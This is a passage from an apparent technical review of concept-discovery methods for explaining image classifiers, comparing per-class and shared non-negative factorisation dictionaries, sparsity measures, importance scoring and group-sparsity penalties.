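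Dictionaries can also divide the same thing into coarser or finer concepts. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) increased the number of concepts for "police van" and found that existing concepts split into finer ones. Suppose one class has a tyre vector (1, 0) and a hubcap vector (0, 1), while another has a single wheel vector (1, 1). The wheel vector is the sum of the other two, but its cosine similarity to each is only 0.71. One-to-one matching can pair the wheel with at most one of them, and the strict criterion rejects both pairs because the wheel has two partners above 0.7. If the wheel were the sum of three such vectors, each similarity would be 0.58, and a threshold of 0.7 would give no match.

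Non-negative vectors make the choice of threshold harder still, because they can't point in opposite directions. If we draw the 512 entries of two vectors independently from an exponential distribution, their cosine similarity will be about 0.5 even though the vectors are unrelated. A threshold that works for vectors with mixed signs can therefore be too lenient for NMF.

An alternative is to compare how concepts respond to the same images. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) does this for two networks, whose activations have different dimensions. It runs CRAFT on each network, then recomputes both sets of codes on a common set of images. One could do the same for two classes in one network, but some concepts would then appear to respond to things they don't represent. For example, the bus dictionary has no vector for a ladder, so when NMF encodes a fire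 engine with that dictionary, the ladder's activation goes to whichever bus concepts overlap with the ladder.

With 1,000 classes instead of two, there are 499,500 pairs to match, and the matches may be inconsistent. For example, the bus's wheel concept may match the fire engine's, which matches the tractor's, which matches the bus's road concept. Simply combining the dictionaries doesn't identify the common concepts either. *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (2024) merged ten class-specific clusterings of handwritten digits, each with 20 clusters, into one clustering of 200, so every original cluster remained separate.

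Naming concepts does not ensure that classes share them. Akash and colleagues ask a large language model for concepts that describe each class, then use CLIP to measure how well each concept matches every part of an image. They use these similarities as fixed codes, so NMF only learns the concept vectors. Because they do this separately for each class, buses and fire engines could each have a concept called "wheels" with a different vector.

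### What is lost without a common dictionary

Separate dictionaries make it hard to see how widely the network uses a cue. If it relied on human faces for 200 classes, faces would appear in 200 lists, at different ranks and with different vectors. Someone would have to match them before adding up their importance.

Confusions between classes are also harder to explain. For example, *FaCT* (2025) notes that when CRAFT is applied to a basketball image that resembles volleyball, it finds a separate "floor" concept for each class, with nothing to connect the two. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to compare classes by proving that, under its assumptions, comparing two classes can separate the concepts unique to each from all the others. In its example, a child comparing cats and dogs learns that cats meow and dogs bark, while fur doesn't stand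 out because both have it. NMF fitted only to cats finds both fur and whiskers but doesn't show which is unique to cats.

Some comparisons are still possible, because the output weights of all the classes apply to the same activations. We can take a wheel vector from the bus dictionary and compute how much it adds to the fire engine score. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, use this to explain why a network prefers class a to class b. When the remaining layers are only a weighted sum, concept i contributes

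uᵢ (w_a − w_b)·vᵢ

to the difference between the two scores, where w_a and w_b are the output weights. A concept that adds 5.0 to "beagle" and 4.8 to "English foxhound" is important for both classes but contributes only 0.2 to the choice between them.

They fitted 10 concepts to beagle images in a ResNet50. Several concepts had large effects on both scores, and they interpret these as general evidence for a dog or hound. More of the concepts favoured "beagle" when the comparison was with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often. Over 202 pairs of classes, removing the top two concepts in the contrastive ranking moved the score difference in the predicted direction more than removing random ones. The contrastive ranking's advantage over ordinary importance scores was clearest for concepts that favour the other class.

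The weakness is that the dictionary comes from beagles, so if foxhounds have a marking that beagles lack, no concept represents it and the explanation can't include it. Visser and colleagues acknowledge that their class-specific concepts don't give a single dictionary for comparing all classes, and propose trying a shared one.

### Fitting concepts to a contrast

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, go further and fit new concepts to each comparison. To explain a single class, their method takes up to 60 images that the network assigns to that class. It sets the grid positions that don't support the class to zero, weights the rest by how much they support it, and extracts six concepts with NMF. For both Alaskan malamutes and Siberian huskies, this gave noses, eyes, ears and fur, and the two explanations looked almost the same.

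To contrast the classes, they train a linear classifier to separate the activations that support each one. The classifier's output z for an activation x is positive when it predicts "malamute". They replace each x with max(z, 0)·x and run NMF again. This removes activations classified as husky and gives more weight to those classified more strongly as malamute. The new malamute concepts included feet on grass, plain grass and the tops of human heads.

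They checked this by pasting a person into 60 images that the network had classified as huskies. The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, while "malamute" rose from 0.203 to 0.265. A black patch of the same shape lowered "malamute" slightly, to 0.189, so covering part of the image doesn't explain the rise. But the person came from an image classified as a malamute, and pasting in a wider range of people would make the result more convincing.

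Their larger test moves the activations of class B perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, towards class A, and checks whether the prediction changes to A. They used each ImageNet class as B with 10 random choices of A, and repeated this five times. The prediction switched for 34.3% of pairs on ResNet50, 29.1% on ResNet-34 and 79.5% on a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial attacks (small changes to an image meant to fool the network). These figures use the best of ten step sizes. The test evaluates only the direction of the boundary, so it doesn't show that the six concepts explain the difference.

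Class contrasting can therefore reveal a cue that is missing from two separate explanations, but it creates another dictionary for each pair of classes. Six concepts for each of the 999,000 ordered pairs of ImageNet classes would make almost six million vectors, again with no links between them.

### The case for separate dictionaries

The main advantage of fitting one class at a time is that it can capture finer detail. If a feature occurs in only one of 1,000 equally common classes, it accounts for a tiny part of the reconstruction error over the whole dataset, and a shared dictionary of 25 concepts would almost certainly leave it out. A dictionary fitted to that class alone may include a vector for the feature. A larger shared dictionary might also keep such details.

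Factorising each class separately also makes the computation easier. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so a 7 × 7 grid gives about 64,000 rows for one class and over 60 million for all of them. A user can explain one class without processing the rest, or run the classes in parallel. The results are simple to display, since a user interested in buses sees 25 concepts instead of having to search through thousands.

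Another reason, according to Akash and colleagues, is that most methods stay within one class to avoid "cross-class confounds". They don't elaborate, but one plausible concern is that when activations come from many classes, the largest differences are between the classes. NMF might then learn one vector for buses and one for beagles, rather than vectors for wheels and ears. This would be especially likely in the last layer.

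### Is the last layer to blame?

Late in training, classifiers show a behaviour called neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. The last-layer activations of training images from the same class gather around their average, the class mean. *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (2022) defines the within-class covariance at any layer as the average over classes of

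(a − μ_c)(a − μ_c)ᵀ

where a is an activation and μ_c is its class mean. Neural collapse means that this matrix approaches zero in the last layer. The class means also spread out evenly. Once we subtract the overall mean, they have equal lengths and the cosine similarity of any two is −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes that is −0.001.

If collapse were complete, the activations would contain no separate wheel concept for classes to share. Every bus would have the same activation, so a single concept vector would reconstruct the class exactly, and 25 concepts could only divide that vector into arbitrary pieces. The direction for buses would also be no closer to the one for fire engines than to the one for beagles. Giving each class its own vector would then be a good solution for a shared dictionary. Fel and colleagues designed CRAFT's recursive step to address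 this problem, since they expect later layers to blend a class's different concepts together.

But practical networks typically do not reach exact collapse, for example because the last layers can't completely rearrange the features they receive, as Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022) note in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*. ResNet-34 couldn't reach it on ImageNet in any case, because a thousand evenly spread class means need 999 dimensions and it has 512. Collapse also describes whole images, whereas ICE factorises grid positions and CRAFT factorises crops, so a crop of a wheel and a crop of a windscreen can still differ. In the beagle results, beagle concepts still raised the foxhound score a good deal in the layer just before the class scores, which also suggests that collapse was incomplete.

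The evidence from earlier layers is mostly indirect. Parker (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most intermediate layers, usually more in the deeper ones. The angles between class means grew steadily with depth, which suggests that classes have more in common in earlier layers. However, almost all of the fall in within-class variance happened in the shallower layers, so going back one or two layers may not recover much detail. Going back much further changes the kind of concept, because earlier layers respond to textures and edges, as Bhusal and colleagues observe. Classes might share those features without sharing a concept for an object part such as a wheel.

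Herdt and Otero Baguer joined the best-matching crop for each of a class's six concepts into one image and tested whether the network recognised the class. ResNet50 recognised 94.1% of classes when the concepts came from the last convolutional layer and 56.3% when they came from an earlier one. Excluding crops from images already assigned to the class lowered these figures to 71.0% and 30.0%. The results fit the idea that late concepts are more specific to their class, but the late crops were also more than twice as wide, so they contained more of the object. The husky and malamute concepts that looked so alike came from the earlier layer, which suggests that the two classes share features there.

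*A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021) gives more direct evidence that sharing depends on the data. Its method learns concepts together with the classifier, for all classes at once. On ImageNet, one concept was used for tigers, cheetahs and several kinds of cat. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten broad classes, each concept belonged to a single class. These are selected examples from networks trained to use concepts, so we can't infer from them how much an ordinary ResNet shares. They show that a classifier can share concepts between similar classes when the method allows it.

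## Does dense, unshared use make the key concepts hard to identify?

A prediction that uses 25 concepts is still easy to explain if two of them account for it and the explanation shows which two. So whether dense use and separate dictionaries make the key concepts hard to identify depends on how influence is spread across the concepts. Researchers measure this spread with several counts that are easy to confuse.

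### Four counts

Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of an image's concept scores, where each class has an output weight for each concept. We can then count four things.

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Concepts per image | Concepts whose score is non-zero for the image |
| Concepts per class | Concepts with a non-zero output weight for the class |
| Classes per concept | Classes with a non-zero output weight on the concept |
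| Concepts that affect a decision | Concepts with a non-zero score for the image and a non-zero output weight for at least one class |

If each of 100 classes uses 5 concepts, there are 500 non-zero output weights. If these weights are spread over 100 concepts, an average of 5 classes use each concept. An explanation of one class lists only 5 concepts, but the classifier's choice depends on all 100, because it compares the scores of all 100 classes. The same classes would need 500 concepts if they shared none, but only 20 if 25 classes used each concept.

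Some questions need only part of the comparison, though. For example, the network's preference for "school bus" over "fire engine" depends only on the weights of those two classes, so at most 10 concepts are involved.

The word "sparse" can refer to more than one of these counts. Wang, Tan and Wang (2024), in *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, use it only for single images, and define sparsity as the share of an image's concept scores that are close to zero. They call having few concepts in total "parsimony", and warn that too many usually lead to redundancy. By these definitions, a dictionary of 25 concepts is parsimonious but not sparse if every image uses all of them. The DINOv2 dictionary is the opposite, with 32,000 concepts and about 8 active per token. Because their sparsity measure is a share, an explanation with more concepts can score higher. An image that uses 42 of 3,000 concepts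 scores 98.6%, while one that uses 5 of 25 scores 80%.

### Sparse classes, dense decisions

In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) measured how many concepts affect a decision in concept bottleneck models, which predict the class from concept scores alone. Training usually penalises the output weights, so each class keeps only a few concepts. Even so, "typically 90%" of the available concepts affected the classification of each image, or about 4,200 in one model.

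A model can use few concepts per class and still use thousands to classify an image if its classes share very few of them. VLG-CBM, whose concepts come from a large language model, is an example. Schrodi and colleagues tested a version limited to an average of five concepts per class, and on ImageNet 3,019 concepts still affected the classification of an average image. With an average of five concepts for each of the thousand classes, the model has 5,000 non-zero weights, so the concepts in use serve at most about 1.7 classes each on average.

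The table gives the share of concepts that affect a decision, followed by the model's accuracy. Label-free CBM also takes its concepts from a language model. The last two rows are for the bottleneck model that Schrodi and colleagues built from discovered concepts.

| Model | ImageNet | Bird species | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – / 80.9% | – / 76.7% | – / 53.7% |
| Label-free CBM | 93.7% / 78.1% | 99.95% / 74.4% | 90.6% / 50.7% |
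| VLG-CBM | 70.2% / 78.8% | 98.7% / 75.4% | 63.3% / 51.7% |
| Discovered concepts, no selection | 100% / 79.8% | 100% / 75.2% | 100% / 52.4% |
| Discovered concepts, TopK selection | 1.4% / 79.3% | 32.1% / 75.0% | 8.9% / 51.2% |

So the 90% figure is about right for Label-free CBM but too high for VLG-CBM on two of the three datasets. The count includes every non-zero effect, however small.

These figures don't measure the density of NMF codes either. Schrodi and colleagues learned their concept vectors with CRAFT's NMF, but scored each image by the cosine similarity between its activation and each vector. That similarity is almost never zero, which is why the table shows 100%. Even after they erased the saw blade from a photograph of a chain saw, the photograph's similarity to the saw-blade concept was about 0.25, down from about 0.5.

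Their remedy is to select concepts separately for each image before computing the class scores. If s is the vector of similarities, the version that worked best is

π(s) = TopK(s − o)

Here o is a vector of learned offsets, one for each concept. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Two alternatives, ReLU and JumpReLU, use a threshold instead. ReLU subtracts the offset from each similarity and sets negative results to zero, while JumpReLU keeps a similarity unchanged if it exceeds the offset. In all three, the class score is a weighted sum of the remaining concept scores, so each concept's contribution is easy to see.

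On ImageNet, TopK cut the number of active concepts per image from 3,000 to 42 and lowered accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on birds and 1.2 on scenes. The classifier evidently didn't need most of the concepts, either because their effects were tiny or because the remaining ones carried the same information.

The number 42 depends on the settings, so we can't treat it as the number of concepts the network actually uses. An earlier version of the study, *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024), reported 21 concepts per ImageNet image at 79.0% accuracy. The researchers also randomly switched concepts off during training to spread the decision over more of them, because their first models relied too heavily on a single concept.

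In a user study, participants strongly preferred explanations from the model with TopK selection to those from Label-free CBM. But the two models differ in which concepts they use as well as how many. Isolating the effect of density would have required comparing the same dictionary with and without selection.

A comparison with random concepts provides a better argument for selection. If a model has as many linearly independent concept vectors as the layer has dimensions, the concept scores determine the activation except for its length, whatever the vectors mean. A dense classifier can then do well even with random vectors, so its accuracy is no evidence that the concepts are right. When Schrodi and colleagues reduced the number of active concepts, accuracy fell quickly with random vectors but stayed high with the discovered ones.

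### Measuring contributions

Instead of counting every non-zero effect, we can ask how many concepts make up most of a class score. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, call this the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC). For one image and one class, they multiply each concept's score by its output weight and take the absolute value. They sort these contributions from largest to smallest, r₁, r₂ and so on, and find the smallest n for which

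r₁ + … + rₙ ≥ τ · (sum of all contributions)

They set τ to 0.95 and average n over all images and classes. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first three make up 95% of the total, so n is 3 although all five are non-zero.

An older measure, the Number of Effective Concepts, counts the non-zero output weights per class. A limit of five per class would allow a three-class model at most 15 concepts. De Santis and colleagues object that a class may need many concepts even if each of its images needs few. ImageNet's pineapple images, for example, show both peeled fruit and plants in a field.

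A bottleneck model with 2,648 concepts, trained for ImageNet, was 72.2% accurate at an NCC of 5, compared with 76.2% for the original network. A model trained to use few concepts can therefore base at least 95% of each class score on about five of them, with accuracy four percentage points lower than the original network's.

A short list of concepts can still be meaningless. In the original VLG-CBM, an object detector marked a concept as present only in images of the classes assigned to that concept. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, the model still nearly matched the original network on bird species, using one or two concepts per prediction. If a concept is marked as present only in images of one class, learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class.

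NCC also measures contributions to each class separately, so it doesn't show which concepts affect the choice between two classes.

### Scoring the concepts of an ordinary network

Ordinary networks have no concept layer to read contributions from, so concept discovery needs a separate step that scores importance.

TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced together with concept activation vectors, measures how the class score changes when an activation moves slightly in a concept's direction. The original TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this change is positive. If the rest of the network is a weighted sum, the rate of change is w·v for every image, where w holds the class's output weights and v is the concept vector. The TCAV score can then only be 0 or 1, so w·v is more informative, though it still ignores how strongly an image uses the concept.

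CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of an output among its inputs. It multiplies each weight in the code by an independent random number between 0 and 1 and recomputes the class score y many times. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(y | all multipliers except the i-th)] / Var(y)

This is the average variance that remains when only concept i's multiplier can change, as a share of the total variance. When the rest of the network is a weighted sum, concept i contributes cᵢ = uᵢ(w·vᵢ) to the class score, and the index simplifies to

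Sᵢ = cᵢ² / (c₁² + … + cₖ²)

Squaring makes the largest contributions look even more dominant. It also removes the sign, so a concept that strongly lowers the class score ranks as high as one that strongly raises it.

Researchers check a ranking of concepts with deletion and insertion tests. Concept deletion removes concepts from the code, starting with the most important, and tracks the network's accuracy. Bhusal and colleagues report the area above the accuracy curve, so a fast drop gives a score near 1. Concept insertion starts from a blank representation and adds the concepts back in the same order, and a fast recovery gives a score near 1. Roughly, insertion tests whether the top concepts are sufficient, and deletion tests whether they are necessary. Fel and colleagues proved that when the remaining layers are a weighted sum, several simple importance scores achieve the best possible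 results on such tests. One of them is occlusion, the fall in the class score when a concept is removed, which in this case equals cᵢ.

The Gini index measures how concentrated the importance scores are. With the k scores sorted from smallest to largest, it is

G = Σᵢ (2i − k − 1) sᵢ / (k Σᵢ sᵢ)

The Gini index is 0 if all k concepts are equally important and 1 − 1/k if only one matters. If n concepts are equally important and the others don't matter, it is 1 − n/k. So with 25 concepts, an index of 0.8 is what five equally important concepts would produce.

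A concept can also have a low class-wide score but be decisive for a minority of images. When Fel and colleagues scored concepts image by image, they found that the network recognised "espresso" in several ways, including by the coffee in the cup, the foam, the latte art and the cup's handle. Latte art could therefore be the main reason for a particular prediction even if it ranked low for the class.

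### How near-duplicates distort the ranking

Redundant concepts can change a ranking even if the network stays the same. Suppose a wheel concept contributes 4 to the "school bus" score, yellow paint contributes 3 and the road contributes 1. If another factorisation of the same activations has two nearly identical wheel vectors that split the wheel contribution equally, each contributes 2, and yellow paint ranks first.

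| Concept | Contribution | Sobol index | Contribution after the split | Sobol index after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 4 | 0.62 | 2 and 2 | 0.22 and 0.22 |
| Yellow paint | 3 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Road | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.06 |

Paint is now the most important concept by either measure. Even if we notice the duplicates and add their Sobol indices, the wheel gets only 0.44, because the index squares each contribution before adding. Adding the raw contributions restores the original 4.

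Deleting one concept at a time can fail to show that a prediction depends on the wheel. Suppose the bus class scores 8 and the best rival class scores 4.5 whatever we delete. With a single wheel concept, deleting it lowers the bus score to 4 and changes the prediction, while deleting the paint concept lowers the score only to 5 and leaves the prediction unchanged. Once the wheel is split into two concepts, deleting either one lowers the bus score only to 6, so no single concept appears necessary.

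TCAV has a different problem. The two wheel vectors point in almost the same direction, so TCAV gives both the same high score and lists the wheel twice. TopK selection can have the same problem, because similar vectors have similar cosine similarities to an image and can take up two of the 42 places.

Importance is split this way only between concepts in the same dictionary. Fitting buses and fire engines separately doesn't divide the importance of wheels in the bus explanation, because the fire engine's wheel vector isn't in the bus dictionary. Separate dictionaries make classes hard to compare, but a misleading ranking of concepts within a class is more likely due to density and redundancy.

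### Does matching the predictions help?

FACE, the method of Bhusal and colleagues, adds the network's predictions to the NMF objective:

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p contains the class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations, q contains those from the reconstruction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Pinsker's inequality limits the sum of the absolute differences between p and q to at most √(2 KL). This bound can be loose. FACE's average divergence of 0.220 on ResNet-34 still allows an average total difference of up to 0.66, out of a possible 2.

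The table shows results for ten ImageNet classes with 25 concepts each. The last column uses the Gini conversion from above.

| Network and method | Insertion | Deletion | Gini | Equally important concepts with the same Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.537 | 11.6 |
| ResNet-34, CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.835 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-34, FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 2.6 |
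| MobileNetV2, ICE | 0.916 | 0.346 | 0.605 | 9.9 |
| MobileNetV2, CRAFT | 0.886 | 0.646 | 0.805 | 4.9 |
| MobileNetV2, FACE | 0.974 | 0.882 | 0.947 | 1.3 |

ICE scores high on insertion and low on deletion, as we would expect from redundant concepts, where a few are sufficient but others can replace them. If accuracy changed all at once, an insertion score of 0.908 would mean that two or three of the 25 concepts are enough to restore it, and a deletion score of 0.484 would mean that about 13 have to be removed before it collapses.

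FACE does better on all three measures, but CRAFT, which has no prediction penalty, already achieves much of the improvement over ICE. On ResNet-34, the deletion score rises by 0.27 from ICE to CRAFT and by another 0.14 from CRAFT to FACE. CRAFT factorises pooled crops, which should give denser codes than ICE's grid positions, yet its importance scores are more concentrated. So a dense code doesn't necessarily spread importance widely.

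The Gini index in these results describes the importance scores, not the codes, so an image could use all 25 concepts and still have an index close to the maximum of 0.96. FACE's rank experiment varied the number of concepts, k, from 5 to 50 on ResNet-34. On ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, insertion and deletion improved sharply up to about 25 concepts and then levelled off, while the Gini index continued to rise. Bhusal and colleagues take the rise to mean that activations become more selective. But adding unimportant concepts is enough to raise the index. If two concepts are equally important and the others don't matter, it is 0.92 with 25 concepts and 0.96 with 50.

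A high score on all three tests also doesn't guarantee a useful concept. If one vector in a dictionary were the average activation of a class, such as school bus, and the other 24 were almost unused, adding that vector would restore most predictions, deleting it would destroy them, and the Gini index would be near its maximum. But the only explanation would be that the image looks like a school bus. There is no evidence that FACE learns such vectors, but these metrics couldn't rule this out, and Bhusal and colleagues did not test the concepts on people.

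Their examples also show how much the apparent key concept depends on the method. For a class of people with grey hair, CRAFT's top concept was the hair, ICE's was the forehead and FACE's was the facial features. FACE's better scores are a reason to prefer its result, but if the concepts are redundant, several of the results could be partly right.

### Do named concepts help?

Akash and colleagues tested Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), their method that uses fixed CLIP codes, on 500 ImageNet classes instead of ten. To measure how similar each image position is to a concept, LAD draws a small red circle at that position and compares the marked image with the concept's name. These similarities are rarely zero, so the codes LAD learns from are almost completely dense. For a new image, LAD keeps the concept vectors fixed and finds the non-negative code that best reconstructs the activations.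 This code can contain zeros.

| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Places365 insertion | Places365 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

On both ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scene photographs, LAD is best on insertion and FACE is best on deletion. On retinal images, where signs of disease tend to occupy small areas, LAD also leads on deletion, scoring 0.954 to FACE's 0.863.

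The most revealing experiment replaced LAD's fixed codes with learned ones, which turns it back into plain NMF on the same grid positions. Both versions preserved 100% of the predictions, and insertion fell only from 0.973 to 0.942, but deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507. By the same rough conversion, one would have to delete about 12 of plain NMF's 25 concepts to change the prediction, compared with two or three for LAD. Two dictionaries can therefore preserve the predictions equally well but differ greatly in how many concepts seem necessary. Deletion also depends on the order of removal, so part of the gap could come from a worse ranking of plain NMF's concepts.

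The number of concepts mattered more for LAD than it did in FACE's experiment. LAD's deletion score rose from 0.860 with 10 concepts to 0.902 with 25 and 0.953 with 50, then hardly changed at 100. A shorter list is easier to read, but 25 concepts may be too few to include everything a class depends on.

LAD discards a proposed name if its CLIP text similarity to an already accepted name is 0.80 or more. This removes near-duplicate names, but concepts with different names can still have similar vectors if they tend to appear in the same places.

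Neither method adds sharing between classes. FACE's penalty uses the predicted probabilities of all classes, but only for images of the class it is explaining, and LAD chooses a new vocabulary for each class. Neither objective penalises the number of concepts per image, and neither paper reports how many are active. Their results show that importance can become more concentrated while the dictionaries remain separate, which may be enough for finding the main concepts for one class.

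### Is a good ranking enough?

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* argues against requiring sparsity. Its method, EZPC, projects an image and a class name onto the same 4,751 named concepts and multiplies the two scores for each concept. The products add up exactly to the class score, so each concept's contribution is known. Hundreds of concepts are active in an average image, but users see only the ten largest contributions.

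Doing without sparsity helps preserve accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, EZPC scored 0.682 on a combined measure of accuracy for classes seen and not seen in training, close to CLIP's 0.693. SpLiCE, which describes each image with a sparse combination of concepts, scored 0.389. Sparsity reduced accuracy much less in the selective bottleneck study, but there the researchers trained a new classifier on labelled images of every class, which isn't possible if a model has to recognise classes for which it has no training images.

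The ranking also contains information about what affects the prediction. Removing the top ten concepts changed 16.9% of predictions, compared with 1.4% for ten random ones. But an average image has 490 active concepts out of 4,751, so ten random ones include only about one active concept. A comparison with ten random active concepts would be fairer. In 83.1% of cases, the prediction stayed the same without the top ten concepts, so the concepts that the user doesn't see are often enough to produce it.

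Near-duplicate concepts may be part of the reason. EZPC's learned concept vectors have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.75. For the class "clock", six of the top ten concepts are about buttons, and "a watch" and "watch" are separate entries. For a hognose snake, both "a snake" and "snakes" appear. Removing some of these concepts leaves others that mean almost the same thing. The ranking is still correct for individual entries, but a user who wants to know how much buttons matter has to add up all the button entries, including any ranked below tenth.

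One could test the ranking view directly by keeping only the top ten concepts and checking whether the prediction stays the same, then merging near-duplicates and checking whether the order changes. It would also help to rank concepts by how much they contribute to the difference between the two highest class scores, as in Visser and colleagues' contrastive ranking.

Testing whether people can find the key concept requires a separate experiment, on a network where that concept is known. One could train a classifier to rely on a planted cue, such as a logo that appears in several classes, and give participants either the full ranked list of concepts, the top ten or a merged list, all from the same dictionary. If they find the logo equally often with all three, density is mostly harmless. Two more groups could see either separate lists for each class or a list from one shared dictionary. Comparing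 these two groups would show whether sharing helps people notice that the same logo affects several classes.

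## Can one non-negative factorisation serve all classes?

The most direct way to give classes a common dictionary is to fit NMF to all of them at once. ICE and CRAFT learn a separate dictionary V_c for each class c. A joint factorisation stacks the activations of every class into one tall matrix and learns a single V, while each class keeps its own block of codes, U_c. It minimises

Σ_c ‖A_c − U_c Vᵀ‖²

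with all entries of U_c and V non-negative. The only change from the per-class objective is that V has lost its subscript. The algorithm can stay the same too. Collins and colleagues already stack the grid positions of several images into one matrix, and those images can come from any class. If buses and fire engines both use concept 7, nobody has to match their wheels afterwards.

Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) argue in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* that one of the two major problems with concept-learning models is that they often fail to learn consistent concepts for similar classes. A joint factorisation allows consistent concepts but doesn't guarantee them.

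### When does a joint fit share concepts?

Let E_joint(k) be the lowest possible error with k concept vectors for all C classes together, and E_sep(k) the lowest total error with k vectors for each class. Then

E_joint(Ck) ≤ E_sep(k) ≤ E_joint(k)

The second inequality holds because the joint dictionary could also be used for each class separately. The first holds because a joint dictionary with Ck vectors can contain all the separate dictionaries. So with 25,000 vectors for 1,000 classes, a joint fit can reproduce the separate solution exactly, including its hundreds of unconnected wheel vectors.

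A small joint dictionary may also contain no concepts shared between classes. If the activations (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) from the earlier example each represent a class, exactly two sets of three non-negative concept vectors fit them without error, apart from scaling and order. One set contains the three parts, each used by two classes. The other contains the three class vectors themselves, each used by only one class.

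When all dictionary vectors are scaled to unit length, the class vectors again have a lower total weight than the parts, 4.24 against 6. Adding a sparsity penalty, the usual remedy for dense codes, therefore leads to the dictionary with no sharing between classes.

The result can be different with four parts, for example when the classes are all six pairs of parts, from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 1). Four non-negative concept vectors then fit these classes exactly only if they are the four parts.

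NMF can't subtract, so any concept vector that contributes to (1, 1, 0, 0) must be zero in the last two channels. The class therefore needs either a vector that covers exactly the first two channels or the first two parts separately, and the other five classes have equivalent needs. Four parts cover all six classes. Three parts cover only three, and a fourth vector that isn't a part can add only one more. No other mixture of four vectors covers more than four classes. Each part serves three classes, so the joint fit has to share parts between classes here.

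A fifth vector doesn't change this, since the dictionary must still contain all four parts. With six vectors, each class can have its own vector. The total weight then falls from 12 to 8.49, and a sparsity penalty is again lowest when classes share no vectors.

A dictionary can also be too small. With k = 1, the best concept vector for the six classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Every class uses it with a weight of 1, so the weights don't distinguish the classes, and half of the total squared size of the activations remains unexplained. A high number of classes per concept therefore isn't a sign of success by itself. The dictionary has to be large enough to have a concept for each part, but too small to have one for every combination of parts.

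The data also have to contain enough different combinations. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* proves a related result in a much more general setting, showing that hidden concepts can be recovered if there is enough diversity across classes. The toy examples are far cleaner than real activations, where a wheel doesn't occupy one channel and images of one class differ from each other. But the examples show that a common V is not enough to make classes share concepts.

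### Switching a concept off for a whole class

A natural addition is a penalty that treats all of a class's weights on one concept as a group:

Σ_c ‖A_c − U_c Vᵀ‖² + λ Σ_c Σⱼ ‖u_cj‖

Here u_cj, column j of U_c, holds the weights of concept j on every activation from class c, and ‖u_cj‖ is its length. All factors are non-negative, and each concept vector again has length one. *Low Complexity Regularization of Linear Inverse Problems* (2014) describes the general form of this penalty, which divides the entries of a vector into non-overlapping groups and adds up the groups' lengths.

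We can work out what the penalty does by updating one column while everything else stays fixed. For each activation in the class, take the part that the other concepts leave unexplained and compute its dot product with vⱼ. Replace negative results with zero, and call the resulting column b. The best new weights are

u_cj = max(1 − λ / (2‖b‖), 0) · b

All the weights shrink by the same factor. If ‖b‖ is λ/2 or less, they all become zero and the class stops using the concept. A penalty on individual weights, λ Σ uᵢ, instead subtracts λ/2 from each entry of b and sets any negative result to zero.

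Suppose each of 100 fire engine images has an entry of 0.5 for the wheel concept. Among 100 beagle images, one has a car behind the dog and an entry of 2, and the other 99 have entries of zero. The two columns have lengths 5 and 2. With λ = 4, the group penalty reduces every fire engine entry to 0.3 and removes the wheel from the beagle class. By contrast, a penalty on single entries with λ = 1 removes the wheel from all 100 fire engine images and leaves an entry of 1.5 for the one beagle image.

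The group penalty thus gives a class a short list of concepts that it uses regularly, but an image in the class can still use every concept on the list. *A General Framework for Group Sparsity in Hyperspectral Unmixing Using Endmember Bundles* (2025) makes the same distinction for data from cameras that record many wavelengths. It separates sparsity across groups, where only a few groups contain non-zero entries, from sparsity within groups, where only a few entries in each group are non-zero. Adding a penalty on individual weights to the group penalty would encourage both kinds of sparsity.

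Switching concepts off for whole classes, as a group penalty does, would hide concepts such as latte art that matter for only a minority of a class's images. It would also hide the car behind the beagle, which may be what made the network misclassify that photograph. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) criticises ordinary sparsity penalties on a classifier's output weights for switching concepts off for whole classes, and selects concepts separately for each image instead.

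### Does the penalty encourage sharing?

The group penalty shortens each class's list of concepts but does not favour sharing concepts between classes. If each class in the toy examples has one image, every column u_cj contains a single weight, so the group penalty equals the penalty on single weights and is also lower for the class vectors. Giving each class n identical images multiplies the group penalty of both solutions by √n, so it remains lower for the class vectors.

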